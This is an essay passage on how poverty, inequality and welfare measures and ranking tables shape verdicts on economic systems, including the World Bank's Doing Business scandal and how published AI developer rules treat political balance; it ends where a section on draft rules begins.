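Defenders of capitalism often cite a chart that shows extreme poverty falling steadily since 1820. In 2019 Bill Gates shared a version by Max Roser, the founder of Our World in Data, and the economic anthropologist Jason Hickel attacked it.

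In *A Response to Max Roser* (Resilience, 2019), Hickel called the poverty line then in use, $1.90 a day, too low to mean much, and pointed out that the number of people living on less than $7.40 a day had grown since 1981 to 4.2 billion. He also objected to joining modern household surveys to estimates based on national output. The output data had no African figures before 1900, and covered only three countries in Asia. When a colonial government enclosed a forest and sold the timber, recorded output rose, but nobody recorded the firewood and game that villagers had lost. Hickel accepted that the incomes of the poor had risen overall.

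In Our World in Data's *Extreme poverty*, Roser argues that statisticians add an estimate of home-grown food and other unpaid production to people's incomes. He also uses higher poverty lines, but defends keeping a very low one because a $30 line would put someone living on $29 and someone living on $1 in the same group. His point about home production is convincing for recent surveys, but much less so for the nineteenth century, when nobody carried out surveys in most of the world.

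Moatsos used another method in *Global extreme poverty*, estimating the cost of a cheap adequate diet for each country and year and adding something for housing, clothing and heating. Even this requires a value judgement. Robert Allen, whose method Moatsos adapted, had tried four minimum diets, from a bare 1,700 calories a day to one with a long list of vitamins and minerals, and chose the third. Moatsos estimates that 76% of the world was extremely poor in 1820 and 10% in 2018. The dollar-a-day method gives a similar figure for 1820, 79%. But Moatsos rates the 1820 data for every region as low quality, and his food prices begin only in 1924.

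Between 1820 and 2018, the number of extremely poor people hardly changed, from 757 million to 764 million, while the number who were not extremely poor rose from about 240 million to nearly 7 billion. People can say there was no progress if they take it to mean fewer people in misery, or a great deal if they take it to mean a better chance of escaping it. Roser now uses Moatsos's series for his long-run chart.

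Hickel, Moatsos and Sullivan (2024) used the same basic-needs approach and found that extreme poverty fell by less than six percentage points between 1980 and 2011, to about 17%, while the number of poor people grew from 1.01 billion to 1.20 billion. In Moatsos's earlier series, the rate was between 30% and 40% in 1980 and below 20% from 2005.

The two series differ mainly over China. The later work takes China's recorded food prices at face value, and the government set those prices so low that hardly anyone seemed unable to afford food. In a related paper, the same researchers put China's rate at an average of 5.6% in the 1980s and found that it rose steeply in the 1990s, when market reforms freed prices. In the earlier chapter, Moatsos had put the rate at 53% for 1980 and warned that goods might not have been available at official prices.

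A low price for rice helps only people who can get rice at that price. Hickel and his co-authors reasonably argue that rationing and price controls can protect poor people better than their incomes suggest, and that China had good health and schooling for a country at its income level. But about 80% of Chinese people lived in the countryside in 1980, and the state's grain rations went mostly to city dwellers. Official prices alone are therefore weak evidence that almost nobody in China was extremely poor.

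The treatment of China even affects whether estimates show that the world halved extreme poverty between 1990 and 2015, the United Nations' goal. The 2024 estimates show a fall from 21.2% to 12%, narrowly missing the goal, while the main estimates in Moatsos's earlier chapter show that the world met it. An assistant can confidently say that a smaller share of people were extremely poor in 2011 than in 1990, since both methods show this. It should have much less confidence in any figure for the nineteenth century or for China in the 1980s, and should not use either series alone to credit markets or planning with ending poverty in China.

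### Asking people how their lives are going

Surveys of life satisfaction let people judge for themselves, usually on a scale from 0 to 10, but researchers still make value judgements when they average the answers. They assume that a rise from 3 to 4 is worth as much as a rise from 7 to 8, and that one person's 7 means the same as another's, a comparison Robbins thought nobody could make. People who have adapted to hardship, like the widows near Calcutta, will also look better off than they are.

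Some researchers measure welfare with life-satisfaction surveys, and others measure how often people feel happy, sad or stressed. Alexandrova notes that a life-satisfaction survey can't show that a person is doing well if they complain constantly, and a measure of mood can't show that a tormented artist's life is going well, even if the artist fully endorses it.

She also cites a 2010 paper in which Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found that higher incomes kept improving Americans' evaluation of their lives but stopped improving their moods above a certain income. If so, whether making rich countries richer does any good depends on which measure is used. That example is weaker now, because in 2023 Kahneman, Matthew Killingsworth and Barbara Mellers reanalysed newer data and found that mood also keeps improving with income for most people, and levels off only among the unhappiest fifth or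 so.

### How much equality is worth

Atkinson found a way to put the value judgement about inequality into a single number that anyone can see and change. In a 1970 paper he asked what income, if everyone had exactly the same, would be as good as the actual unequal distribution. He called this the equally distributed equivalent income. For *n* people with incomes *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, it is

*y*ₑ = [(*y*₁^(1−*ε*) + … + *y*ₙ^(1−*ε*)) / *n*]^(1/(1−*ε*)),

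where *ε* is the degree of aversion to inequality. When *ε* is 0, inequality doesn't matter and the formula gives the ordinary mean. When *ε* is 1 the formula as written breaks down, because it would divide by zero, but as *ε* approaches 1 the result approaches the geometric mean, so economists use that.

Suppose country A has three people with incomes of 10, 20 and 90, and country B has three with 25, 30 and 35. The mean income is 40 in A and 30 in B, so A ranks higher. B ranks higher by the geometric mean, which is about 26.2 in A (the cube root of 10 × 20 × 90) and 29.7 in B (the cube root of 25 × 30 × 35).

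| Aversion to inequality (*ε*) | Country A | Country B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 30.0 | A |
| 0.5 | 32.6 | 29.9 | A |
| 0.7 | 29.8 | 29.8 | About level |
| 1 | 26.2 | 29.7 | B |
| 2 | 18.6 | 29.4 | B |

B's figure hardly moves, because its incomes are already nearly equal. A's falls quickly, and the order changes when *ε* is about 0.7.

Few users have an opinion about *ε*, but an assistant can turn it into a question they can answer. In Atkinson's formula, a small gain for one person is worth 2^*ε* times as much as the same gain for someone with twice the income, or about 1.6 times as much when *ε* is 0.7. The assistant could ask, "If one person earns twice as much as another, how much would you let the richer one lose so that the poorer one gains £1?" A user who would accept a loss of more than about £1.60 should prefer B, and one who would accept less should prefer A. The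 British Treasury's 2022 guidance on appraising projects suggests a value of 1.3 for the equivalent figure, which would put B ahead.

A conservative and a socialist could both use this table, even if they disagree about how much inequality matters. The assistant should tell both of them where the ranking changes, because "A is ahead unless you care a fair amount about inequality" is more useful than either ranking alone. Real comparisons are harder because A's total income might shrink if its government redistributed it, and economists would have to estimate by how much.

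### What holds on almost any measure

Even if every measure of welfare contains a value judgement, an assistant can report some comparisons without relying on its own preferences, because they come out the same way on every measure that people seriously propose. Economists say that one situation dominates another when it is at least as good on every measure in a given set and better on some.

Sen used the old story of Nero enjoying himself while Rome burned to argue against a strict reading of Robbins. We can conclude that the fire reduced the total welfare of Romans without an exact way to compare Nero's pleasure with a shopkeeper's grief. It's enough to rule out the extreme view that Nero's pleasure counted for more than everybody else's suffering combined.

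In 1983 Anthony Shorrocks published a simple test for incomes, which adds them up from the poorest person upwards. The running totals are 10, 30 and 120 for A, and 25, 55 and 90 for B. B is ahead for the poorest person and for the poorest two, but A is ahead for all three, so neither dominates and the ranking depends on *ε*. A third country, C, has incomes of 20, 30 and 75. Its running totals of 20, 50 and 125 are higher than A's at every step. C therefore ranks above A at every value of *ε* above 0, and on any similar measure that favours higher incomes and approves of transfers from richer people to poorer ones, even though C's richest person has less than A's.

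South Korea is far ahead of North Korea in average income, length of life and access to food, so it ranks higher under any plausible weighting of the three. An assistant can say that South Koreans are better off without specifying a weighting. It does need to specify one when it ranks France and the United States, because Americans have higher incomes while the French live longer and work less.

The share of the world's people living in poverty has fallen since 1990 at both the $3 and $8.30 a day lines, so this finding doesn't depend on choosing between them. It may not hold at a much lower line, however, because, as Roser notes in Our World in Data, the incomes of the world's very poorest people have not risen over recent decades. The different lines also rely on the same household surveys, so an error in those surveys would affect all of them.

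Dominance still involves some value judgement, because somebody has to decide which measures belong in the set. A person who put equal incomes above everything else would prefer three people with 5 each to country C. But an assistant that says "on any measure that counts higher incomes as good" has made a very modest assumption, and users can see what it is.

### Liberty, rights and desert

All these measures describe what people end up with, but apart from Sen's capabilities, they capture little of how people got it or what they were free to do. If the government of country B assigned everyone a job and forbade them to leave, Atkinson's formula would still give 29.7. The formula also gives the same result whether the person with 90 in country A invented a vaccine or bribed a minister for an import licence.

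Many people think such facts matter more than the totals. Nozick judged a distribution by how people had come by their property, so he would not have used the running totals. He would also have objected to moving from A to C by taking 15 from the richest person, if that person had come by the money honestly. A Marxist would disagree with Nozick about almost everything else but would also want to know how people got their money, and would ask whether the 90 came from other people's work.

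The Human Development Index, which Sen helped to design, leaves out political freedom, although his idea of capability includes it. The United Nations published a separate index of human freedom in 1991 and soon dropped it after governments objected. Private organisations still publish such indexes, and the choices in them are at least as contentious as those in measures of welfare. For example, indexes of economic freedom usually give a country a higher score for lower taxes. A social democrat might answer that a woman is freer if she can leave a bad job without losing her health insurance, even if she pays more tax for it.

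Some people would accept a little less liberty for much more security, and an assistant can show them how a ranking changes with the weight they give each. That won't help a user who regards rights as limits on what a government may do, whatever the benefits, so the assistant should also describe the facts in words beside the figures. East Germany, for example, guaranteed its citizens work and shot some of those who tried to leave. A person who thinks no government may shoot people for trying to leave will rank East Germany below West Germany regardless of their incomes, and the assistant should include that view when it lists which value judgements lead to which ranking.

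## How scoreboards change the verdict

An assistant can choose sound measures, get every figure right and still produce a table whose winner depends on how the measures are divided into rows. Suppose it compares systems X and Y in five rows. X did better on growth and innovation, and Y did better on poverty, life expectancy and inequality, so Y wins 3–2. The user then asks for more detail on growth, and the assistant replaces that row with rows for GDP per head, productivity and real wages. X leads on all three and now wins 4–3.

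| Five rows | Leader | Seven rows | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | X | GDP per head | X |
| | | Productivity | X |
| | | Real wages | X |
| Innovation | X | Innovation | X |
| Poverty | Y | Poverty | Y |
| Life expectancy | Y | Life expectancy | Y |
| Inequality | Y | Inequality | Y |
| **Total** | **Y, 3–2** | **Total** | **X, 4–3** |

The three new rows add little evidence about which system did better, because GDP per head usually grows quickly where productivity does, and wages tend to follow. But they raise growth's share of the total from 20% to 43% and reduce each of the other four subjects from 20% to 14%. A supporter of Y could respond by splitting life expectancy into infant and adult survival, and inequality into income and wealth. If Y led on all four, it would win 5–4. Merging rows can also change the result. If the assistant combined poverty and inequality in the original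 table under "distribution", the result would be a 2–2 draw.

### Other ways to change the winner

Every table leaves something out, and the omissions can decide the result. In a comparison of East and West Germany, a row for unemployment makes the East look better, and a row for the choice of goods in shops makes the West look better. Giving every row the same weight is also a value judgment, because it means treating innovation as exactly as important as life expectancy, which hardly anyone believes.

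The choice of units can also change the verdict. If income per head rises from $10,000 to $14,000 in X and from $2,000 to $4,000 in Y, X gained more dollars but Y grew faster. An assistant that converts figures into marks out of 100 also has to decide where the scale begins and ends. Suppose life expectancy is 78 in X and 82 in Y. On a scale from 50 to 85 years, Y leads by 11 marks, but on a scale from 75 to 85 it leads by 40.

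The choice of dates can reverse the verdict. Soviet growth looks impressive from 1928 to 1970 and dismal from 1960 to 1989. The choice of countries can have the same effect. Switzerland and Haiti both have private ownership and markets, but a table in which Switzerland alone represents capitalism will look very different from one that uses Haiti. Norway is often used to represent social democracy, but part of its wealth comes from oil.

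Even the order of the columns may have some influence. Political scientists found that in Ohio's 1992 elections, where the order of names varied between precincts, candidates gained about 2.5 percentage points on average from being listed first. Voters who know little about the candidates are probably more swayed by order than a user with firm views on socialism.

Ticks and colours hide uncertainty. A green tick looks the same whether X leads by a lot or by less than the margin of error. If X's lead on real wages in the seven-row table is too small to be sure of, that row should be marked "too close to call", and the score becomes 3–3.

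### How readers respond

In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When they described one programme as saving 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When they described the same programme as letting 400 people die, only 22% chose it. A 2014 replication with 36 groups found the same effect at roughly half the size. An assistant has a similar choice in how it describes the poverty row. If the poverty rate falls from 4% to 2% in Y and from 4% to 3% in X, Y has halved poverty and X has cut it by only a quarter. If the assistant instead reports the share of people who are not poor, the result is 98% against 97%, which most readers would consider about equal.

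A table also changes judgements by putting things side by side. In a 1996 paper, Christopher Hsee asked students what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw only one offered more for the intact dictionary ($24 against $20), while those who saw both offered more for the longer one ($27 against $19). Anyone can judge a torn cover, but it's hard to tell whether 10,000 entries is a lot without a second dictionary.

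Hsee's result partly supports using tables, since a dictionary's number of entries matters more than its cover. The Gini coefficient is a common measure of inequality, but most people can't say whether 0.31 is high or low until they see another country's figure. Once they see 0.31 beside 0.33, though, they may treat a trivial difference as a reason to prefer one system.

The closest evidence on splitting rows comes from research on how people weigh criteria. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, gave people three objectives and described some in more detail than others. People gave significantly more weight to the objectives described in more detail, whichever method the researchers used to elicit the weights, though the bias was somewhat smaller when people judged whole options. Employees of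 an electric utility showed a similar bias in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*. That paper's proposed explanation is that people start by weighting every criterion equally and then adjust too little.

This finding is about averages, and Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) warn in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* that group averages don't describe individuals and also tend towards equal weights. A later experiment, *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, found that splitting a criterion could lower its weight as well as raise it. An assistant therefore can't predict how a particular user will react to an extra row, although the row's effect on a simple count of wins is certain.

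Guhling and Römeis (2026), in *Event-Splitting in Choice under Risk*, tested how the layout of a table affects choices. Their 400 participants chose between pairs of gambles for real money. Each row was a gamble, and each column was a possible outcome whose width matched its probability. The researchers then split the column that favoured the safer gamble into two, leaving the prizes and odds unchanged. The share of people choosing that gamble rose by about 19.5 percentage points. A second split added 6 or 7 points, and a third added very little.

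Column position mattered less. Moving part of the divided column to the far right weakened the effect by roughly 9 points, and swapping two undivided columns changed choices by less than 5 points. People have no political loyalty to a gamble, so a convinced socialist or libertarian would probably be harder to sway. Still, these participants could see every number and had a financial reason to read carefully, and most users will read an assistant's table with less care.

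Readers also seem to notice a ranking more than the information behind it. In a 2013 study of American college rankings, Michael Luca and Jonathan Smith found that a college received about 1% more applications when it rose by one place. When the magazine that published the rankings listed colleges alphabetically, with the quality data and the method still available, the ranks readers could have worked out for themselves had no effect on applications.

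### The World Bank's Doing Business index

The best-documented case of a scoreboard going wrong is the World Bank's Doing Business report, which ranked about 190 countries each year by how easy their rules made it to run a company. Governments designed reforms around it, and the Bank cited it in lending projects worth $15.5 billion. Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues (2021), in *Doing Business*, an external review that the Bank commissioned, explain how the ranking worked. Local experts, many of them lawyers, estimated the time and money that an imaginary firm would spend if it obeyed every rule. Staff converted the answers into 41 scores with the formula

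100 × (worst − *y*) / (worst − best),

where *y* is the country's result and "worst" and "best" are the ends of the scale. They averaged the 41 scores into ten indicators, and the ten indicators into a total, with equal weights at each step.

Equal weights treated some very different things as equivalent. One of the 41 scores covered both whether a plaintiff could have a defendant's property seized before trial and whether courts gave a woman's testimony the same weight as a man's. The imaginary firm was also a poor guide to real firms. Alfaro and colleagues cite research that found almost no correlation across countries between the experts' estimates of the time needed to start a business and the times that actual firms reported.

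The founders of the World Bank's Doing Business index originally treated less regulation as better, partly because they had central planning in the former Soviet bloc in mind. Sandefur and Wadhwa, in *Why the World Bank Should Ditch the "Doing Business" Rankings*, call this "an extreme libertarian stance", because the index counted the cost of a safety rule to firms but not its benefits to workers or customers. The Bank later softened the approach. For example, it added scores for the quality of building controls and stopped giving extra credit for total business taxes below 26.1% of profits. By the end, the total score combined two different ideas of good policy, so it was hard to say what a high rank meant.

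Chile's rank in the World Bank's Doing Business index moved between 25th and 57th from 2006 to 2017. Ghosh writes in *World Bank Should Scrap Doing Business Index* (2020) that it consistently worsened under the socialist president Michelle Bachelet and climbed under the conservative Sebastián Piñera. Sandefur and Wadhwa recalculated the ranks with a fixed set of indicators and countries, and found that changes of method had caused nearly all of the movement. They doubted that anyone had targeted Bachelet, and the discrepancies were much smaller for most other countries. Shantayanan Devarajan, a senior economist at the Bank, replied in the Center for Global Development's *Wrong Criticisms of Doing Business* (2018) that the Bank had consulted widely before changing the method. He added that a rank only compares a country with the others. That is true, but it means a newspaper reader who saw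 Chile's rank fall couldn't tell whether Chile itself had changed.

The scandal that ended the index was about China. In October 2017 a finished draft put China in 85th place, down from 78th, while the Bank was asking its member governments for more capital. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), a report by lawyers the Bank hired, describes several ways staff tried to improve the result. Including Hong Kong's data would have put China 70th. Using only the better of Beijing and Shanghai, instead of a weighted average, would have raised some of China's rivals too. In the end, staff looked for figures that were open to "reasonable question" and changed three of them, including the credit China received for a law on secured loans. This added nearly one point to China's score and returned the country to 78th.

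One point made a difference of seven places in the ranking because so many countries had almost the same score. The first two ideas would also have changed the rank without falsifying anything, since they were about which places should represent China and how to combine them. An assistant makes the same kind of decision when it chooses countries to represent socialism, and usually no one notices.

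The investigators attributed the pressure on staff to aides of the Bank's president and to Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive. Niepelt's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings* quotes her statement that she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role. The International Monetary Fund's board reviewed the matter and kept her as head of the Fund. The investigators also found improper changes to the 2020 figures for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. The World Bank discontinued the report on 16 September 2021 (World Bank, 2021).

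Its replacement, described in the World Bank's *Business Ready 2025* (2025), draws on surveys of 58,000 real firms and about 5,000 experts. It gives each country separate scores for regulation, public services and how efficiently firms can operate in practice. The 2025 edition covered 101 economies, and the Bank plans to reach 164 by the end of 2026. The Bank's Norman Loayza told Reuters, "We actually don't even use the word rank in the report" (Lawder, *World Bank launches new business climate survey*).

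Other people have ranked the countries anyway. In The Manila Times' *Philippines ranks 53rd in World Bank's 2025 business readiness report* (2026), the head of a Philippine government agency welcomes his country's place in the middle of the list. Rwanda's national paper, The New Times, also reported a ranking in *Rwanda takes top spot in Africa's 2025 business rankings*.

### Indices of economic freedom

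Users who ask about capitalism's record will often encounter two indices of economic freedom. The Fraser Institute's *Economic Freedom of the World* (2025) combines 45 components in five areas: size of government, the legal system and property rights, sound money, freedom to trade internationally, and regulation. The Heritage Foundation's *Methodology* (2026) averages 12 equally weighted components. Both organisations favour free markets. The latest Fraser index ranks the United States fifth of 165, according to the Hoover Institution, while the Heritage Foundation's *Key Findings of the 2026 Index of Economic Freedom* (2026) ranks it 22nd. The two editions cover different years, but they also use different components. Heritage, for instance, has a separate component for the health of the public finances, which lowers the score of a country with large deficits.

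Weighting countries by population can change even the headline drawn from a single dataset. The Fraser Institute's *Global economic freedom declines for fourth straight year* (2025) reported a decline. Mitchell (2025), in *EFW 2025*, an approving commentary on the same report, noted that the average had risen slightly, though not after adjusting for population. An unweighted average counts a reform in Estonia as much as one in India.

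Supporters use these indices to argue that economic freedom makes countries richer, and many studies find that the two go together. In 2014 Joshua Hall and Robert Lawson, who helps compile the Fraser index, counted 198 studies that used it to explain some outcome. More than two-thirds linked economic freedom to something good, such as faster growth, and fewer than 4% linked it to something bad.

Critics accept much of this but repeat the objection to the Griers' study, that an average doesn't show which component helped. A country with high taxes that scores 5 out of 10 for size of government and 8.5 in each of the other four areas averages 7.8, the same as a country with low taxes that scores 9 for size of government and 7.5 in each of the others. Fredrik Carlsson and Susanna Lundström separated the components in a 2002 study and found that economic freedom did matter for growth, but that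 some parts of the index had no significant relationship with growth and others had a negative one.

Growth may also improve the scores, since a prosperous government can more easily pay for good courts and avoid printing money. Inferring cause and effect from a comparison of countries at one moment is therefore risky. Studies that follow countries after a reform, as the Griers' did, provide better evidence.

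The Heritage Foundation's *The 12 Economic Freedoms* (2026) concedes that freedom "resists narrow definition", but both indices treat a smaller state as freer. If an assistant used either index as a row in the user's table comparing capitalism with socialism, capitalism would score higher partly by definition. The assistant would do better to report inflation, property rights and taxes separately.

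### The case for keeping the table

Someone making a table has to choose criteria and apply them to every system. An essayist can praise one system for its growth and criticise another for its inequality without comparing them on the same measure. In a table, the missing comparisons would be obvious because they would leave empty cells.

Readers can also check a table quickly. Sandefur and Wadhwa could expose the problem with Chile's rank because the Bank had published figures for each indicator. An essay about Chile's business climate would not have included the figures they needed to recalculate the rank. The user asked for a table and may well have a good reason, such as revising for an exam or planning a debate. If the assistant refuses, she can get one elsewhere, perhaps with less careful figures. The Bank's managers defended their ranking similarly, arguing that someone else would publish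 one if they didn't.

They also argued that rankings attract attention and open the way to a more detailed discussion. A Cato Institute commentary went further, saying that dropping the ranks would destroy the report's usefulness. Attention helps an institution that wants governments to change their laws, but an assistant needs it much less because the user is already reading. Bloomberg Businessweek's *The World Bank's Regulation Rankings* took the middle position that the Bank should keep the survey but drop the ranks. That seems the better model for an assistant, since explicit criteria and easy checking come from the rows and figures and don't require a total.

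### What an assistant can do instead

The simplest remedy is to give no total, as Alfaro and colleagues recommended to the Bank. This removes the assistant's own verdict, but anyone can still count ticks in a five-row table, just as officials worked out rankings from Business Ready. Replacing ticks with actual figures makes counting less tempting, because readers can see from "life expectancy, 78 and 82" how big the difference is. The assistant should also put closely related measures in one row, so that counting does less harm.

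Ranges avoid false precision. Writing "growth lower by 1 to 3 points a year" is more honest than a red cross, and it lets the reader see when the ranges for two systems overlap. In experiments published in 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that giving a numerical range reduced people's trust in a figure only slightly, while a vague verbal warning reduced it more. This may reassure developers who fear that admitting uncertainty will lose them trust. But ranges don't solve the problem of choosing rows and weights, and they make a large table tiring to read.

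The assistant can also let the user set the weights, as the OECD has done since 2011 with its Better Life Index. This respects her values, and the assistant can quickly recalculate the totals. It works less well if she doesn't know whether innovation should count for 10% or 25%, and the research on splitting suggests that her answer will depend partly on how many rows each subject has. The assistant should therefore ask her to weight broad subjects first, then divide each subject's weight among its rows. In the running example, growth would keep its 20% however many rows it had, and Y would still win by 60% to 40%.

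An assistant can also report whether the ranking stays the same under other reasonable choices. One method is to try every possible set of weights and count how often each side wins. If all sets of weights are equally likely, X wins 31% of the time with the five-row table and 66% with the seven-row table, because the extra rows again give growth more weight. Varying the weights can't correct a bias in the rows, so the assistant has to vary the rows, dates and countries as well.

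A threshold is more useful than a percentage. For example, X wins the five-row table only if growth and innovation together count for more than half of the total. This stays true if the assistant splits growth into three rows, provided X leads on all of them. A user can also compare the threshold with her own priorities without choosing five separate weights. But the threshold treats narrow and wide leads alike, so the assistant should report the figures too.

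Replacing the table with prose gives the assistant room to explain that a country was at war or that a figure is disputed. This is often the best choice for claims about economic systems, because a claim linking "socialism" to "growth" has to specify which country, which years and compared with what. But the assistant can still favour a side through what it mentions and in what order, and a word like "only" or "impressive" can convey a verdict just as a green tick does, while being much harder to spot. Prose is also nearly unreadable for a user comparing eight countries on six measures.

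A small table of dated figures for named countries, followed by a short paragraph, would probably best serve the user who wanted capitalism, socialism and social democracy scored. The paragraph could say, "The market economies here grew faster. Whether that makes them the better choice depends on how much you value growth against security and equality, and choosing different countries could change the results." If she still wants a total, the assistant can calculate one using her own weights and tell her what would reverse the ranking.

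## Writing the rule for an assistant

A small table of dated figures followed by a short paragraph would suit one request, but developers need a written rule that covers thousands of requests and that outsiders can hold them to. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published such rules, and the US government has added conditions for the models it buys.

### What the developers ask for

"Claude's Constitution" says Claude should be rightly seen as fair by people across the political spectrum. By default, it should lean towards balanced information on political questions, not offer unsolicited opinions, use neutral terms and make the best case for most viewpoints when asked. It should be accurate and thorough on politically sensitive subjects, and try to represent several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". The January 2026 version and the one on Anthropic's website both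 have this wording.

The "or" in that phrase is easy to misread. Most economists who have studied rent control agree that it reduces the supply of rented homes, but people disagree about whether protecting existing tenants is worth that loss. Because there is no moral consensus, a cautious model could give several perspectives on the whole subject, including the finding on supply. A better reading is that the model should give several perspectives on the moral question and a plain answer on supply. The demand for accuracy supports this reading, but the model has to infer it.

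Askell and Carlsmith deliberately leave such things to judgement. They accept that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but they worry that training a model on a narrow rule can change its broader character. A model that always had to recommend professional help, even when this didn't serve the user, might come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about helping. A flat ban on ranking economic systems could do similar damage if it taught the model to avoid every conclusion that sounds political.

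OpenAI relies more on sorting questions by type. On factual questions, its models should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, they should describe the range of views without taking a stance, but should plainly call slavery or genocide wrong. When a topic has several perspectives, they should present the strongest arguments for each, and give each attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how well the evidence supports it. Where no valid opposing view exists, they should answer directly and avoid "false neutrality".

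OpenAI illustrates false neutrality with easy cases, such as whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. A model is more likely to go wrong on findings that most specialists accept and many voters reject, such as that a carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules. A model that treats any dissent as a valid opposing view could hedge on every finding in economics, because somebody always dissents.

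That text dates from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later revisions, in December 2025 and August 2026, and mention no change to the passage on objectivity. The August revision clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which is relevant to questions such as "Why has socialism failed everywhere?"

### Taxing the wealthy and praising Stalin

According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a good sample answer brings out a difficult conflict and takes a clear stance on how to resolve it. The sample on whether to raise taxes on the wealthy doesn't do this. It doesn't specify the tax, the country or the starting rate, or indicate how large any effect is. It also treats the two sides slightly unequally, asserting that higher taxes can raise significant revenue but attributing the danger to investment and growth to "opponents".

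A model could decline to answer the "should" and still give some idea of size:

> "In the United States, a modest rise in the top income tax rate would very probably bring in more money. The top federal rate is 37%, and even with state taxes the total is usually below 55%. Economists' estimates imply that revenue peaks at a total rate between 58% and 84%. The evidence on growth is mixed. Whether the revenue is worth having depends on what you think the rich owe and how the government would spend it."

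This is shorter than OpenAI's answer, and both supporters and opponents of higher taxes could use it. Because it contains numbers, it could also be proved wrong, which is hardly possible for an answer without them.

In another OpenAI sample, a user asks for an argument that Stalin was a good leader. The model should write it, and OpenAI counts a refusal as a violation. The approved response first distinguishes effective leadership from moral goodness and mentions the millions who died through collectivisation, purges and the Gulag, then turns to industrialisation.

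The assistant is right to write the argument, since a student preparing for a debate needs to know what Stalin's defenders say. But OpenAI's sample essay in favour of limiting buildings to three storeys begins without a caveat, so a developer has to decide which essays need one. If an essay defending Stalin needs a caveat because of the number of deaths, so does an essay praising the British officials who governed India during the famine of 1876–78.

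The essay's claims about industrialisation must also be true. The assistant can write that Soviet output grew quickly in the 1930s, but it shouldn't credit collectivisation with that growth, because even Allen, who is fairly favourable to the early Soviet plans, found that collectivisation added little to it.

### What operators and users can change

Balance is only a default at both companies. At OpenAI, users and developers (customers who build products on its models) can override truthfulness and objectivity, but only with an explicit instruction, because OpenAI doesn't want a hint to change these defaults. A user who quotes Marx should therefore get the same account of Soviet shortages as one who quotes Hayek, unless she asks for a Marxist account.

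Anthropic calls its business customers operators. The table compares what each company allows.

| Change | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Replace balanced answers with one side's view | A developer or user can, explicitly | An operator can, for example for debate practice |
| Ask for a one-sided essay | A user can | A user can, and can also turn off the disclaimer |
| Make the model tell users something false | A developer can, explicitly, but this may break OpenAI's usage policies | An operator can't, if it could deceive the user |

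The last row could matter a lot in economics. Suppose a lobby group builds an assistant and instructs it to tell voters that income tax cuts pay for themselves. Under OpenAI's rules the model could comply, although the group might lose its account. Claude could present the group's case for tax cuts but shouldn't assert the false claim.

Users may not know that anyone has changed the default. In one of OpenAI's samples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model then flatly tells a user that it opposes the policy. OpenAI acknowledges that this user may not know about the instruction. In ChatGPT itself, the company has promised never to use system messages, its own hidden instructions to the model, to intentionally compromise objectivity.

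### The American government's conditions

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which set two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. The truth-seeking principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The ideological neutrality principle bars models from manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas", and bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgements unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

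The order gave diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of a dogma. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the budget office's December memo on carrying out the order, restates the principle without the example.

New contracts for language models must include terms on both principles. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report answers that violate the principles. At a minimum, sellers must provide documents such as a usage policy and a description of the model, along with a channel for complaints. An agency can also ask how the developer has instructed the model to respond when information is contradictory or open to interpretation. If a seller refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

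The Department of Energy (2026) applied the memo to its own purchasing with a letter on 8 May. The memo exempts national security systems, though it encourages compliance where practicable. It doesn't regulate what chatbots tell the public, and it will lapse in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

In economics, it is hard to tell a dogma from an unwelcome finding. Economists on the left and right agree that tariffs usually reduce general welfare, but an official in a government that favours tariffs might report an answer saying so as ideological. The truth-seeking principle would protect that answer, but a company that could lose a contract may prefer a vaguer one, because blunt answers are more likely to draw complaints. The ban on partisan judgements also applies only to those built in intentionally, so it doesn't cover a slant that a model absorbed from its training text.

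### What the published rules leave open

Neither company defines consensus or acceptance precisely enough to settle a hard case. For example, 65% of economists surveyed in 2020–21 agreed, some with provisos, that a minimum wage raises unemployment among young and unskilled workers. One model could call that a consensus and another a dispute. An assistant can avoid the problem by reporting the figure, the date and the group surveyed instead of using either label.

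OpenAI's formula also doesn't say what to do when acceptance and evidence diverge. For example, many voters believe that income tax cuts pay for themselves, although the evidence is against it. A sensible approach is to base the space a view gets on how widely it is accepted, and the assistant's confidence on the evidence. The assistant would properly explain why people believe that tax cuts pay for themselves, and say clearly that at American tax rates they don't. Askell and Carlsmith handle confidence better, since they tie it to evidence even when official bodies disagree with it.

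"Did socialism leave people worse off?" is partly a factual question and partly a moral one, so it doesn't fit either of OpenAI's categories. A model that classifies it as "factual" will use some measure of welfare without mentioning that it chose one, while a model that classifies it as "moral" may leave out the evidence on incomes and shortages.

Scoring economic systems is even harder, because people lack the kind of shared standard for a good economy that mathematicians have for a good proof. In OpenAI's closest example, a user submits the same proof of Pythagoras's theorem twice, once under the name Mike and once under Maria, and the model should give both the same mark. An assistant can apply part of this to economies, since a given growth rate should earn the same credit whether the government called itself socialist or capitalist.

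### Four draft rules

A developer who favoured balance with restraint could write:

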